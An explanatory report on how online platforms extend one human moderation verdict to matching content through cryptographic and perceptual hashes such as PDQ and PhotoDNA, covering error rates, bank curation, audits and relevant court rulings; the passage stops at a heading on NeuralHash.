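# Copying one human verdict to similar content: how errors spread and how to limit them

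## What it means to copy a human verdict to similar content

Online platforms receive far more photographs, videos and posts than people can review, so they reuse human decisions. A person examines one item and decides, for example, that it is a doctored photograph or a recruitment video for a terrorist group. Software then searches for similar items and labels or removes those too, without a person checking them. Fact-check labels on Facebook and blocks on known images of child abuse both spread this way. Companies that build AI systems do something similar when they apply a person's rating of one answer to many answers like it.

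Copying a verdict to similar content saves a great deal of human work, but it also spreads mistakes. A reviewer's misjudgement of one post would otherwise harm one user, but when software copies it, it affects everyone who posted the same picture. Even a correct verdict can cause errors if the software applies it to something that only looks like the item the reviewer saw.

### From one judgement to many

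Suppose somebody posts a picture of a shark swimming along a flooded motorway. A fact-checker finds that the shark came from another photograph and marks the picture "altered". This label is the *source verdict*, a human decision about one item that software then applies to others. The next day a stranger reposts the picture, and software adds the same label to the repost without a person judging it. This second label is a *copied verdict*.

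To copy a verdict from one post to another, the software has to recognise that both contain the same picture. It does this by computing a fingerprint of each file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint as an identifier, or hash, that an algorithm derives from the file. A *cryptographic hash* changes completely when any bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. Two people who download the shark picture from the same page have files with the same cryptographic hash, but if one of them saves it again at lower quality, the hashes no longer match. A *perceptual hash* stays the same or close when an image or video changes slightly, so it would still connect the lower-quality version, or a screenshot with a thin border, to the original.

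Some systems instead use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model produces for each item. Items the model treats as similar get similar numbers. Phone photo search works in roughly this way, so typing "dog" finds photos of different breeds even when their pixels differ greatly.

The fingerprint then goes into a *bank*, a stored list of judged items that the software compares new content against. Banks usually store hashes rather than the items themselves, so companies can share their findings without sharing the material. *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool* (Clegg, 2022) gives the example of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body whose shared database holds a hash for each terrorist image or video.

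When a new upload arrives, the software fingerprints it and measures its distance from the entries in the bank. The *threshold* is the largest distance, or the lowest similarity score, at which two items count as a match. A phone gallery that looks for duplicate photos will miss most of a burst of near-identical shots if its threshold is too strict, but a loose threshold may lead it to offer to delete the only shot in which everyone's eyes are open. Twitter chose strict matching when it let volunteers attach a note to an image, and so to every tweet carrying it. It told users that matching would "err on the side of precision" and would miss some pictures that a person would call the same, according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*.

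Finally, a match triggers an action. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes the company's full procedure in its ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Reviewers choose content to bank, and two must agree before anything is added to a bank on dangerous organisations. Software turns each item into a hash and stores it in a bank for one policy or one section of a policy. Meta can set a bank to delete matches, put a warning screen over them, leave them alone, or only inform a human reviewer's decision. It can check content against a bank as people upload it, and can also check everything already on the site.

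One human verdict can have different consequences for the content that matches it. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) explains that, where Facebook still works with fact-checkers, an ordinary post that matches a false item gets a label and is shown to fewer people, while a matching advertisement is rejected. Smaller platforms can send matches for human review instead. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a manual page for an open-source moderation tool, shows how to write a rule that puts each match in a review queue.

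### Why platforms do it

The most obvious reason to copy verdicts is volume. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, and no workforce could review them all. Copying is also fast, because software can block a known video at upload, before anyone sees it. And a moderator who has judged footage of a killing doesn't have to watch each re-upload.

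Every safeguard against wrongful copying has to be weighed against cases where copying falls short, such as one from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of a ruined Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it. Meta's software put it in the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but the queue was longer than they could handle and they never reached it. Agence France-Presse had rated a very similar video as false. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) suggests that Meta copied ratings too narrowly (its phrase for copying is "fanning out") and that a line of added text may have been enough to prevent a match.

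### Look-alikes, collisions and two error rates

The Haifa video was probably a *near-duplicate* of the one that the fact-checkers had rated. A near-duplicate is an item that is almost the same as another, though its meaning may differ. For example, two posters for a concert that differ only in the date are near-duplicates. A verdict that one poster breaks the rules on nudity would also fit the other. But if the verdict was that the poster gives the wrong date, software that copied it to the corrected poster would make a *false match*, which is a match between items that should not share a verdict.

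False matches can also join things that nobody would confuse. Suppose a photograph of a white plate on a pale tablecloth has the same hash as one of the full moon behind thin cloud. This is a *collision*, in which two visibly different items share a hash. If the plate's hash differs slightly from that of a headlamp in fog, but the difference is within the threshold, the pair is a *near-collision*, and the software still treats it as a match. The plate and the moon would be a *natural collision*, because nobody altered either picture to cause it. People can also cause collisions on purpose. Young and colleagues recommend that a person check possible matches from perceptual hashes, partly because of collisions and attacks.

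Anyone who quotes an error rate for matching should say which of two rates they mean. The *per-comparison rate* is the chance that one pair of items falsely matches. The *per-item rate* is the chance that one new item falsely matches anything in the bank. The per-item rate is usually much higher, and it rises as the bank grows because each new item has more chances to match falsely. Similarly, the chance that one particular stranger shares your birthday is about 1 in 365, but the chance that at least one of a hundred strangers does is about 24%.

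### Four ways a copied verdict can be wrong

*The source verdict was wrong.* The person misjudged the original item, as when a Meta reviewer put a cartoon criticising Colombia's police into a bank for criminal organisations. Better matching makes this worse, since the software then finds more of the copies. A second reviewer can catch the error before the item is banked, and appeals can catch it later. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that suspends a source verdict once enough appeals against its copies succeed. If twenty people appeal against the label on the shark picture and eighteen of them win, the software stops applying the label until somebody has reviewed it again. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a similar feature that pauses a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals.

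A circuit breaker works only if people appeal, and few do. Meta reported that in the second half of 2025 Facebook removed over 3.4 million items in the European Economic Area under its policies on health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or censuses. Users appealed roughly 3,000 of these removals, about one in a thousand, and Facebook restored 2,081 items. At that rate, a wrong verdict copied to fifty items would most likely draw no appeal. People who lose a legitimate post probably appeal more often, since many of these removals did not involve copying and the owner of a fake account has little reason to appeal.

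A correct verdict can spread to the wrong item when the match is false. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, acknowledged that a correct label on a doctored photograph of Donald Trump spread to the genuine one in this way. How often this happens depends on the choice of fingerprint and threshold. An operator can measure it with a *calibration set*, a collection of items that people have judged and that the operator holds back for testing. A person who reviews matches before anything happens to them can also catch false matches.

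The two errors also need different repairs. The operator has to remove a wrong source verdict from the bank. After a false match, the entry should stay because it still catches real copies. The operator should instead add the innocent look-alike to an *ignore list*, a bank of items judged acceptable, which prevents later false matches on them. A safe-senders list in an email program does the same for a dentist's reminder that keeps landing in spam. An operator who cannot tell the two errors apart may well delete a good entry or keep a bad one, which is why some of Meta's teams were building a tool to separate reviewers' mistakes from faults in the matching.

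Even when the match is correct, a copied verdict can be wrong because the context differs. A supporter may post a terrorist group's video to praise it, while a broadcaster posts the same clip to report on it. Even a perfect fingerprint of the clip cannot tell these posts apart. One remedy is to choose carefully which verdicts to copy. "This photograph is altered" holds almost anywhere the photograph appears, whereas "this post praises violence" depends on the words around the picture. The other remedy is to ask people about the copies. On Facebook, volunteers who rate a proposed note also say whether it should go on identical or nearly identical posts, and the note spreads only if enough of them agree, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. The Oversight Board's rulings have a similar limit, in that Meta must consider extending them to "identical content with parallel context".

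*Everything was right except the severity of the action.* If someone reposts the shark picture as a joke, it is fair to label it "altered" but not to suspend the person for a month. Platforms can prevent this error in the rule that sets what action follows a match, and a mild first action also limits the damage when one of the other errors gets through. *Incident 1585* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, describes a bug at Discord that year that banned more than 8,000 accounts, many over harmless images, when it should only have paused their uploads temporarily.

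### An invented example

Suppose a platform's reviewers issue 10,000 source verdicts and get 1% of them, or 100, wrong. Software copies each verdict to 50 other items, so 5,000 of the 500,000 copied verdicts repeat a reviewer's mistake. Over the same period, users upload a billion items. At a false-match rate of one in a million per item, the software also acts on 1,000 items it should have left alone. In total, 6,000 of its 501,000 actions are wrongful, or about 1.2%. Errors of context and excessive actions would add to that total.

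On these numbers, reviewer errors cause more wrongful actions than false matches do. Halving the reviewers' error rate would prevent 2,500 wrongful actions, while a perfect matcher would prevent only 1,000. But if the false-match rate were one in 100,000, there would be 10,000 false matches, and matching would be the bigger problem.

Fifty copies per verdict is plausible. According to Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025), Facebook used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label over 27 million items in the European Union in the second half of 2024, or about 180 items per article. Instagram used over 43,000 articles to label over a million items in the same period, or about 23 per article. An article is only a rough stand-in for a source verdict, since fact-checkers can attach one article to several posts. With 180 copies per verdict, the imaginary platform would take 19,000 wrongful actions,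 although their share would fall slightly to about 1.1%.

The same record can look very different depending on the denominator. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. By that measure the imaginary platform's error rate is 0.0006%, because the denominator is the billion uploads instead of the 501,000 actions. A rate below 0.1% could still mean many mistakes, since 0.1% of even a hundred billion items is a hundred million. An auditor of such a system will usually want the share of actions that were wrong.

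Averages also hide how unevenly people share things. Suppose that one of the 100 wrong verdicts concerns a picture that spreads widely, and leave everything else as it was:

| Copies of that one picture | Wrongful actions | All actions | Share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,000 | 501,000 | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 10,950 | 505,950 | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 105,950 | 600,950 | 17.6% |

The reviewers get 99 of every 100 verdicts right in the last row, just as in the first. A check of their work would probably show only that, because an auditor who draws 200 of the 10,000 source verdicts at random has a 2% chance of picking the one that caused the damage. If the auditor draws 200 of the copied actions instead, about 33 of them will come from that one picture.

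## Deciding which verdicts may be copied

Software keeps applying a banked verdict long after the reviewer made it. The first safeguard is therefore the decision to bank an item at all. That decision needs a stricter standard than the verdict itself, because a reviewer can be right about one post and software should still never apply the verdict to anyone else's.

### The Colombian police cartoon

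In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user commented on someone else's post with a cartoon imitating the crest of the National Police. It showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person on the ground. Its text included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

The comment stayed up for 16 months. In January 2022 Meta's software removed it after matching it to an image that a reviewer had mistakenly added to the bank for criminal organisations. By then three people had viewed it and nobody had reported it. The user appealed and lost. Meta dropped its original reason but decided that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence instead. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

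The software had also removed the cartoon from other people's posts. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals. The successful appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta reversed the remaining removals and canceled the penalties on users' accounts only after the Oversight Board chose the case.

The Board judged the removals by the human-rights standard that a restriction on speech must be necessary and proportionate. Removing a cartoon that broke no rule served no legitimate aim, and the Board called the scale of the error "extremely disproportionate". Meta had counted the removals but barred the Board from publishing the number. The Board considered such mistakes most serious when they silence criticism of the state, as these did. It also objected that Meta audited its banks one at a time and so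 had no measure of matching accuracy under each policy.

It made three recommendations:

1. Meta should reassess a banked item when users often appeal against its matches and often win, and should tell the Board what rates trigger the reassessment.
2. Meta should limit the time between flagging an entry for another review and removing it from the bank if it breaks no rule. It should also give the Board data on its progress over the following year.
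3. Meta should publish, for each policy, the error rate for items that it banked by mistake, and explain how content enters the banks.

These recommendations, like the correction tools Meta later described in its reply, mostly concern mistakes already in a bank. In its reasoning, the Board also told Meta to strengthen the procedure for adding items, and suggested more staff, better training and more time for each decision. But it did not recommend any rule about which kinds of verdict belong in a bank.

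### Is the verdict about the file or about the post?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital-rights group, proposed such a rule in its comment to the Board on the cartoon. Because matching ignores context, the group wanted Meta to remove matches automatically only when the content breaks the rules in every context, and to send all other matches to a moderator.

An operator can turn this into a question to ask before banking anything: *could somebody post this same file in a way that deserves a different verdict?* If so, the verdict depends on the caption, the speaker, the purpose or the date, and the hash contains none of these. Often one verdict about an item passes this test while another fails:

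| Item | Verdict that fits every copy | Verdict that depends on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | "This is illegal abuse imagery" | Very few |
| Terrorist group's video | "This group made the video" | "This post supports the group" |
| Satirical picture | "This picture is a montage" | "This post deceives people" |
| News footage of a massacre | "This shows dead bodies" | "This post celebrates the killing" |
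| Burn victims in a first-aid video | "This shows severe injuries" | "This post mocks the victims" |

The last row resembles a real case. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes four posts that the company removed for graphic violence and later restored. One showed people with burns after a gas truck exploded in Mexico City, while a voice explained that pouring water on the burns would have introduced bacteria. Another showed someone peeling skin from a hand, with a caption about the risk of infection. Meta does not attribute these removals to matching, but if it had banked the clips, software would have wrongly removed every nurse's repost as well.

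A third post, from a news organisation, included an image of a slit throat, and Meta restored the post behind an age-restricted warning screen. The screen suits any copy of that image because it depends only on what the image shows. Similarly, an operator can often bank a description of what the content shows and leave a person to judge why it was posted.

Even for abuse imagery, the easiest row of the table, a verdict can depend on knowledge from outside the file. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated*, asked two Dutch police reviewers to explain why they had disagreed about 49 items. The most common reason was that one reviewer had recognised a picture as part of a known series. Such a picture can look neutral by itself, but Dutch case law allows police to classify a whole series as illegal if at least one item in it shows explicit abuse. Software can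 still safely copy this verdict, because the picture belongs to the series wherever it appears.

Some captions gave a neutral picture a sexual meaning, and the reviewers were unsure whether text alone could make a picture illegal. If the words are inside the picture, a cryptographic hash would match only the captioned version, but a perceptual hash might also match the innocent picture without the words. If the words are in separate text beside the picture, no hash of the picture includes them, so the verdict should stay out of the bank.

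### Who may add an item

A verdict of the right kind can still be mistaken, so operators also decide how many people must agree to it. Rottier and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and described the rules at five organisations that run hash databases, without saying which organisation used which rule. The strictest rule requires three identical votes, and one organisation that uses it also hides earlier votes from each reviewer. Another requires three votes and accepts only severe images of real children under 13, which keeps its database below 500,000 entries while the others hold millions. A third varies the number of reviewers with the difficulty of the item and requires several when the child might be 14 or older. The organisation with the largest database, over 10 million entries, went from three reviewers to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. The remaining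 one lets its members add hashes directly and relies on other members to dispute mistakes afterwards.

To test how much the extra votes help, Rottier and colleagues had Dutch police experts classify 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already reviewed. The two new reviewers agreed on 89.4% of files when they could not see earlier votes, and on 97.1% of a different set when they could. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.670 to 0.893.

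The higher figure probably makes the process look more reliable than it is. One reviewer said that in doubtful cases they looked at what the others had answered, and a vote based on an earlier vote adds little new evidence. An operator who wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

When votes were visible, at least one of the three reviewers still disagreed about roughly 8% of files. This figure measures how often a third reviewer gives an operator a reason to look again. Rottier and colleagues discuss it as a possible false-positive rate, but that is too pessimistic, because a disagreement doesn't reveal which reviewer is wrong. In some of these cases, the dissenter may have missed real abuse.

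A third review exposes one more person to the psychological strain of viewing abuse, which all 14 experts mentioned. It also takes time, and reviewers in a hurry make mistakes. "I reviewed 120,000 images yesterday. I probably missed something," one said. The experts split seven to seven on whether two reviewers should be enough in future. Rottier and colleagues recommend two for most hashes used in automatic takedowns, with a third when a reviewer flags an item as uncertain. That seems a sensible default, provided reviewers notice when they are uncertain.

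For political speech, what reviewers know may matter more than how many there are. A reviewer who knew Colombian politics would have been more likely to recognise the cartoon as a protest against the police. But specialists are scarce, and false or violent posts can spread while they work through a queue, as the AI-generated video of Haifa did. An operator can keep the queue short by sending specialists only the political items that software would otherwise delete without further review. The police study compared reviewers with similar expertise, so it does not estimate how many mistakes a specialist would prevent.

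Expiry dates help with verdicts that were right when they were made but no longer are. A government may take a group off its terrorist list, or a claim that fact-checkers rated unproven may turn out to be true. If entries expire after two years, somebody has to judge them again or let them lapse. Rejudging every entry in a bank of 10 million would take about 13,700 reviews a day, even with one reviewer per item. For abuse imagery, the work would be distressing and almost pointless, because such verdicts rarely change. Expiry makes more sense for disputed claims and for groups whose legal status can change.

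### When reviewers share a mistake

Extra reviewers are most useful when their mistakes are independent. The invented platform's reviewers issued 10,000 verdicts and got 100 wrong. If a second reviewer checked every verdict and repeated 1% of those mistakes, one wrong verdict would remain, and a third reviewer of the same quality would almost certainly catch it.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 mistakes happen because the whole team learned in training to misread the rule. The second reviewer catches nearly all of the other 50 but repeats every misreading, so about 50 wrong verdicts survive. Adding a third reviewer with the same training would still leave about 50. At 50 copies each, those verdicts lead to about 2,500 wrongful actions.

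Real conditions may be close to this. All the experts Rottier and colleagues interviewed had received the same Interpol training, along with training at their own organisations. The police experiment also treated an answer as correct when all three reviewers agreed on it, so it could not have detected a mistake they all made.

The error with the cartoon is harder to diagnose. Meta's rules for that bank require two reviewers to agree. Reviewers who handled the appeals agreed with the banked verdict in 5 of 215 cases. If the people who banked the cartoon erred at the same rate and worked independently, both would have made the mistake about once in 1,850 attempts. Chance alone would produce a few such entries in a large enough bank. But the two may also have shared a misleading instruction, or one may have followed the other's decision.

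To catch shared mistakes, an operator needs a second reviewer who differs from the first in some relevant way. This could be someone from another team, or someone who answers a plainer question, such as "What does this picture show?", before learning which rule is at stake. Moderators who handle matches can also help if they are allowed to challenge bank entries, as the Center for Democracy & Technology recommended they should be. It also warned that telling moderators about a match could sway their judgement of the new post.

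### The audit of the US hash list

An operator can also have outsiders check the entries already in a bank. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, keeps a list of hashes of child sexual abuse material that technology companies voluntarily use to scan their services. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), it adds an item to the list only after a triple review. In 2023 it hired Concentrix, a company that provides content moderators, to check every entry.

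Concentrix (2024) assigned nine moderators to the work. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023 they examined 325,885 videos and 213,037 images, 538,922 items in all. Two moderators independently compared each item with the definition in US federal law. They found 59 exceptions:

| Reason for the exception | Items |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the legal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime outside the definition | 5 |
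| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult | 2 |

That is about one entry in 9,100, which matches the published result that 99.99% of items met the definition. NCMEC removed all 59 entries in under five business days.

This is strong evidence that the list contained few glaring mistakes, but weaker evidence about subtle ones. Reviewing 538,922 items twice meant almost 120,000 reviews per moderator in eight weeks. The moderators spent 40–65% of their working time on reviews, so assuming eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds per review, and most of the items were videos. They also knew that NCMEC had already approved everything they saw, because their task was to agree or disagree with its assessment. NCMEC had trained them on its review system too, but gave no direction once the audit began.

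For a harder test, an auditor could mix in items that the list's owner had rejected, without telling the reviewers which ones they were. If the reviewers approved many of the rejected items, their agreement about the rest would mean less.

NCMEC valued the audit, which Concentrix donated, at $300,000, or about 56 cents per entry for two reviews. That is cheap for a list whose matches lead to police reports. The audit checked only the entries, and an accurate list can still produce false matches if the hashing or the matching threshold is poor.

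### How far the law extends a verdict

Sometimes a court or a statute decides how widely a platform must copy a verdict. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, an Austrian politician sued over a defamatory post. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in October 2019 that a national court that has found a post illegal may order the hosting company to remove identical and "equivalent" content, even though EU law forbids member states from making hosting companies monitor everything that users post.

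Under CJEU (2019), a post counts as equivalent only if its message is essentially unchanged, it contains the elements that the court order specifies, and any differences in wording do not force the host to make "an independent assessment". Suppose a court bans the sentence "The mayor stole the flood money". Software can handle "The mayor has stolen the flood money" without much judgement. "Did the mayor steal the flood money?" may be an accusation or a reporter's question, so the order could not cover it, because someone would have to decide which it is.

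This limit spares hosts from deciding difficult legal questions, but it may also remove a safeguard. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2019), the ruling seems to prevent courts from requiring platforms to have employees review and correct their filters' decisions. A text filter would match a newspaper's trial report that quotes the banned sentence, because the words are identical.

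A German case now tests the same limit. Since 2015, Facebook users have shared a picture of the Green politician Renate Künast that falsely quotes her as saying integration begins when "you as a German" learn Turkish. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) explains that the quotation apparently distorts a remark from a 2010 television debate, in which Künast told another guest that integration starts with remembering a fellow guest's name. Meta deleted the copies that Künast reported but left up many others at different web addresses.

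A Frankfurt court ruled in April 2022 that Meta must find and delete every variant of the picture with the same core content, without Künast having to report each one. It also awarded her €10,000. In January 2024 the higher regional court upheld most of the ruling but not the payment, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. Meta says it would need moderators to find the variants, because software cannot do it alone. Künast replies that a private person cannot employ 30 people to search the world for such posts.

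Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which is hearing Meta's challenge, first waited for an EU ruling in another case, about the online marketplace company Russmedia. That ruling came in December 2025. According to Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026), a German law firm's summary, a platform operator can be responsible under data-protection law for personal data in users' posts even without knowing what the posts contain. The German judges still had questions, which they referred to the EU court on 27 October 2026. One is whether a platform must check similar content only automatically or also by hand. Until the EU court answers, the duty to look for variants of a picture remains unsettled.

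Manual checks would cost Meta money, but they would protect people who repost the picture to debunk it. Software that matches only the picture would delete their posts too.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out these duties in a letter to companies, *The Take It Down Act*, and encouraged them to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing and to share the hashes with other platforms. FTC (2026) announced that enforcement had begun on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

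The next day the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies, without formally finding that any had broken the law. Lawyers still could not say what "reasonable efforts" required, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The meaning of that phrase affects which kind of hash a platform needs, because a cryptographic hash misses re-saved copies that the person in the picture would surely call identical. In September 2026 the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints about platforms that missed the deadline.

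Verdicts about consent are also poorly suited to a bank. Nobody can tell from the file whether a person consented, and the answer can differ from one post to the next, since a performer may publish a photograph on one site and object to a stranger's copy on another. The Act gives platforms little reason to investigate. According to a summary on Mondaq, it protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image proves lawful, but a platform that leaves up an image it should have removed can be penalized. If a platform that removed a lawful image has also shared its hash, other companies may remove the image too.

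## Choosing how similarity is computed

An operator who has decided that a verdict fits every copy of an item still needs a definition of "copy" that software can apply, and each kind of matcher uses a different one. A matcher discards some information about each item and compares the rest, so its false matches are mostly between items that differ in what it discarded. For example, a matcher that discards colour will match a red campaign rosette with a green one. Before choosing a matcher, the operator should check that it keeps the information the verdict depends on.

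### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash depends on every byte of a file, but not on its name or the account that posted it. Different files almost never match by accident, but people can now deliberately create different files that match under MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used cryptographic hashes.

The remaining risk is that an identical file deserves a different verdict. Suppose a reviewer bans a post whose picture failed to load, and mistakenly adds the grey "image unavailable" placeholder to the bank of banned images. Software would then block that placeholder wherever it appeared.

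Operators sometimes use exact matching without realising it. For video, ROOST's open-source moderation tool uses MD5, which matches only identical files. The claim in its manual that known content will match reliably even after slight modification can therefore hold only for images.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

For images, the same tool uses PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), PDQ owes much to an older algorithm, pHash, but its engineers built it from scratch. Because the design is public, anyone can follow how it works. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the manual page of an independent implementation, lists five steps:

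1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Convert each pixel to a single brightness value. Green counts for about 59% of it, red for 30% and blue for 11%.
3. Blur the result and shrink it again, to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values.
4. Describe the grid as a sum of wave patterns, using a calculation called the discrete cosine transform. Some patterns are broad, such as a gradual change from a light left side to a dark right side, and others are fine stripes. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns, arranged 16 × 16, and drops the finer ones.
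5. Find the median of those 256 strengths. Write 1 for each pattern above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The second step makes some colours indistinguishable. For example, pure red at full strength (255) and pure green at about half strength (130) both have a brightness of 76. The third step removes small print. Each row of the grid covers about 1.6% of the picture's height, so a line of small print becomes a row or two of grey. The last step removes contrast. If someone darkens every pixel by a fifth, all 256 strengths and their median shrink by a fifth, so the bits stay the same apart from rounding.

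To compare two hashes, software counts the positions at which their bits differ. This count is the *Hamming distance*. Here it is for three invented hashes of 16 bits:

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 0 |
| Re-saved copy | 1011 0110 1000 0101 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1010 0101 0110 | 8 |

The copy differs from the original at the sixth and tenth bits. The unrelated picture differs at half of the bits, which is the average for two random strings of bits. With a threshold of 3, only the copy would match.

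Each of these hashes contains eight 1s, because the median splits the values in half. If one bit changes from 0 to 1, another has to change from 1 to 0, so the distance between two hashes is always even. The same holds for PDQ hashes of reasonably detailed pictures, which contain 128 1s and 128 0s. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, gives 30 differing bits as a good limit for a confident match, while Meta's guidance, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, gives 31. These limits are nearly equivalent, because two detailed pictures can't differ by exactly 31 bits. Unrelated pictures differ by 128 bits on average.

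### Which edits PDQ survives

The Australian test used 225,887 images that police had seized in ten child-abuse investigations. The researchers altered each image in several ways and compared its new hash with the old one, using the limit of 30:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Convert to another file format | 99.96% still matched |
| Shrink to a 256-pixel thumbnail | Nearly all still matched |
| Add a word up to half as wide as the shorter side | Most moved by fewer than 10 bits |
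| Add an opaque logo a quarter the size of the shorter side | Just over half no longer matched |
| Crop away a few per cent of the picture | Typically no longer matched |
| Rotate by more than about 5 degrees | Typically no longer matched |

The cropping result contradicts the manual page, which says that similar pictures keep a low distance "despite being cropped". In the test, even removing less than 5% of a picture moved its hash past the limit, and removing about 20% made the distance nearly random.

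PDQ can also produce eight hashes per picture, one for each quarter-turn and mirror image. This helps match flipped pictures, but helps much less with cropped ones. When Dalins and colleagues compared cropped pictures with all eight hashes, the closest hash was still about 57 bits away on average. Matching them would require a distance limit of nearly 60 bits, which would produce many more false matches.

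For an operator who copies verdicts, the row about the added word matters most. PDQ's tolerance of a word in the corner is appropriate when the verdict is "this is abuse imagery", but it causes false matches when the verdict concerns the wording. Two memes made from the same template may have identical or nearly identical hashes even if only one is a threat. An operator who wants to reuse a verdict on words inside a picture should extract the words and compare them separately.

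Facebook released a companion algorithm for video, TMK+PDQF, which samples 15 frames a second and combines their fingerprints over time. It recognised videos that the researchers had compressed or reduced to half size, but missed many copies when they added a five-second title screen before the original footage.

### Blank walls and chessboards

Pictures with little detail cause a different problem. The median always splits the 256 strengths in half, even when they are all close to zero. In a photograph of a blank wall, a faint shadow or compression noise determines which patterns are above the median. Photographs of two different walls lit from the same side may therefore share most of their bits, while two saved copies of the same photograph may not match.

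PDQ guards against this with a *quality score* from 0 to 100, which measures how much the brightness changes between neighbouring points in the 64 × 64 grid. Meta recommends discarding any hash that scores 49 or below. The operator should apply this threshold to both new uploads and the bank, since one featureless entry in the bank could match many innocent pictures. Some prohibited pictures, such as very dark ones, will then have no usable PDQ hash, but a cryptographic hash can still catch exact copies of them.

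A chessboard is a poor subject for a hash, even though its strong contrast earns it a high quality score. When an empty board fills the frame, its left half is a mirror image of its right half with the colours swapped, and the same is true of top and bottom. This symmetry makes at least 192 of the 256 pattern strengths exactly zero. In a real screenshot, the pieces and compression noise determine those 192 bits, and the board determines the other 64. If the 192 bits behaved like coin tosses, two different games would be 96 bits apart on average instead of 128. That is well above 31, so PDQ should normally tell them apart, but two clean, nearly empty boards could easily match.

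A coarse matcher can give many different images the same hash. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, removed exact duplicates from a set of Flickr photographs and hashed a million of them with six algorithms. One of these, ColourHash, records the distribution of colours in 44 bits. It produced three hashes that were each shared by more than 20,000 photographs. There are 17.6 trillion possible 44-bit hashes, so if each photograph had been equally likely to get any of them, the chance of any two matching would have been only about 3%.

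A longer hash does not always spread photographs better across different values. Blockhash has 256 bits, like PDQ, but it works from the average colour of blocks, and it produced groups of 52 and 54 photographs that each shared a single hash. No PDQ hash covered more than five photographs. McKeown and Buchanan also cite earlier work in which plain backgrounds and smooth gradients weakened Blockhash, while repeating patterns weakened pHash. Because Blockhash and pHash fail on different pictures, requiring both to agree should remove some false matches but miss more copies.

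*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the 2026 bug at Discord hit people who had posted images of grids, including chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft. The bug explains the bans, but not why software matched a chessboard to abuse imagery. An operator can look for entries that match harmless images by comparing each new entry with a large sample of ordinary uploads before switching it on. An entry that matches dozens of unrelated pictures shouldn't go live.

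### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is the standard tool for matching child-abuse imagery. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. It appears to work from edges, the places where brightness changes sharply, so its false matches probably tend to be between pictures with edges in similar places.

A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, which hold 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Counting the bits that differ between two hashes would work badly, because almost equal numbers can differ in every bit. For example, 127 is 01111111 in binary and 128 is 10000000. Software therefore takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers. If three of the numbers are 120, 40 and 200 in one hash and 118, 43 and 200 in another, the differences are 2, 3 and 0. Adding them gives a distance of 5. The more common Euclidean distance squares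 the differences, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 3.6. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones with the same total.

The secrecy makes PhotoDNA hard to audit. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their comparison because they could not readily obtain it. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, had to rely on leaked code, and reports unaltered pictures that differed visibly but had close hashes. Microsoft can check a disputed match in detail, but a platform that licenses PhotoDNA can do little more than compare the two pictures by eye.

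### NeuralHash

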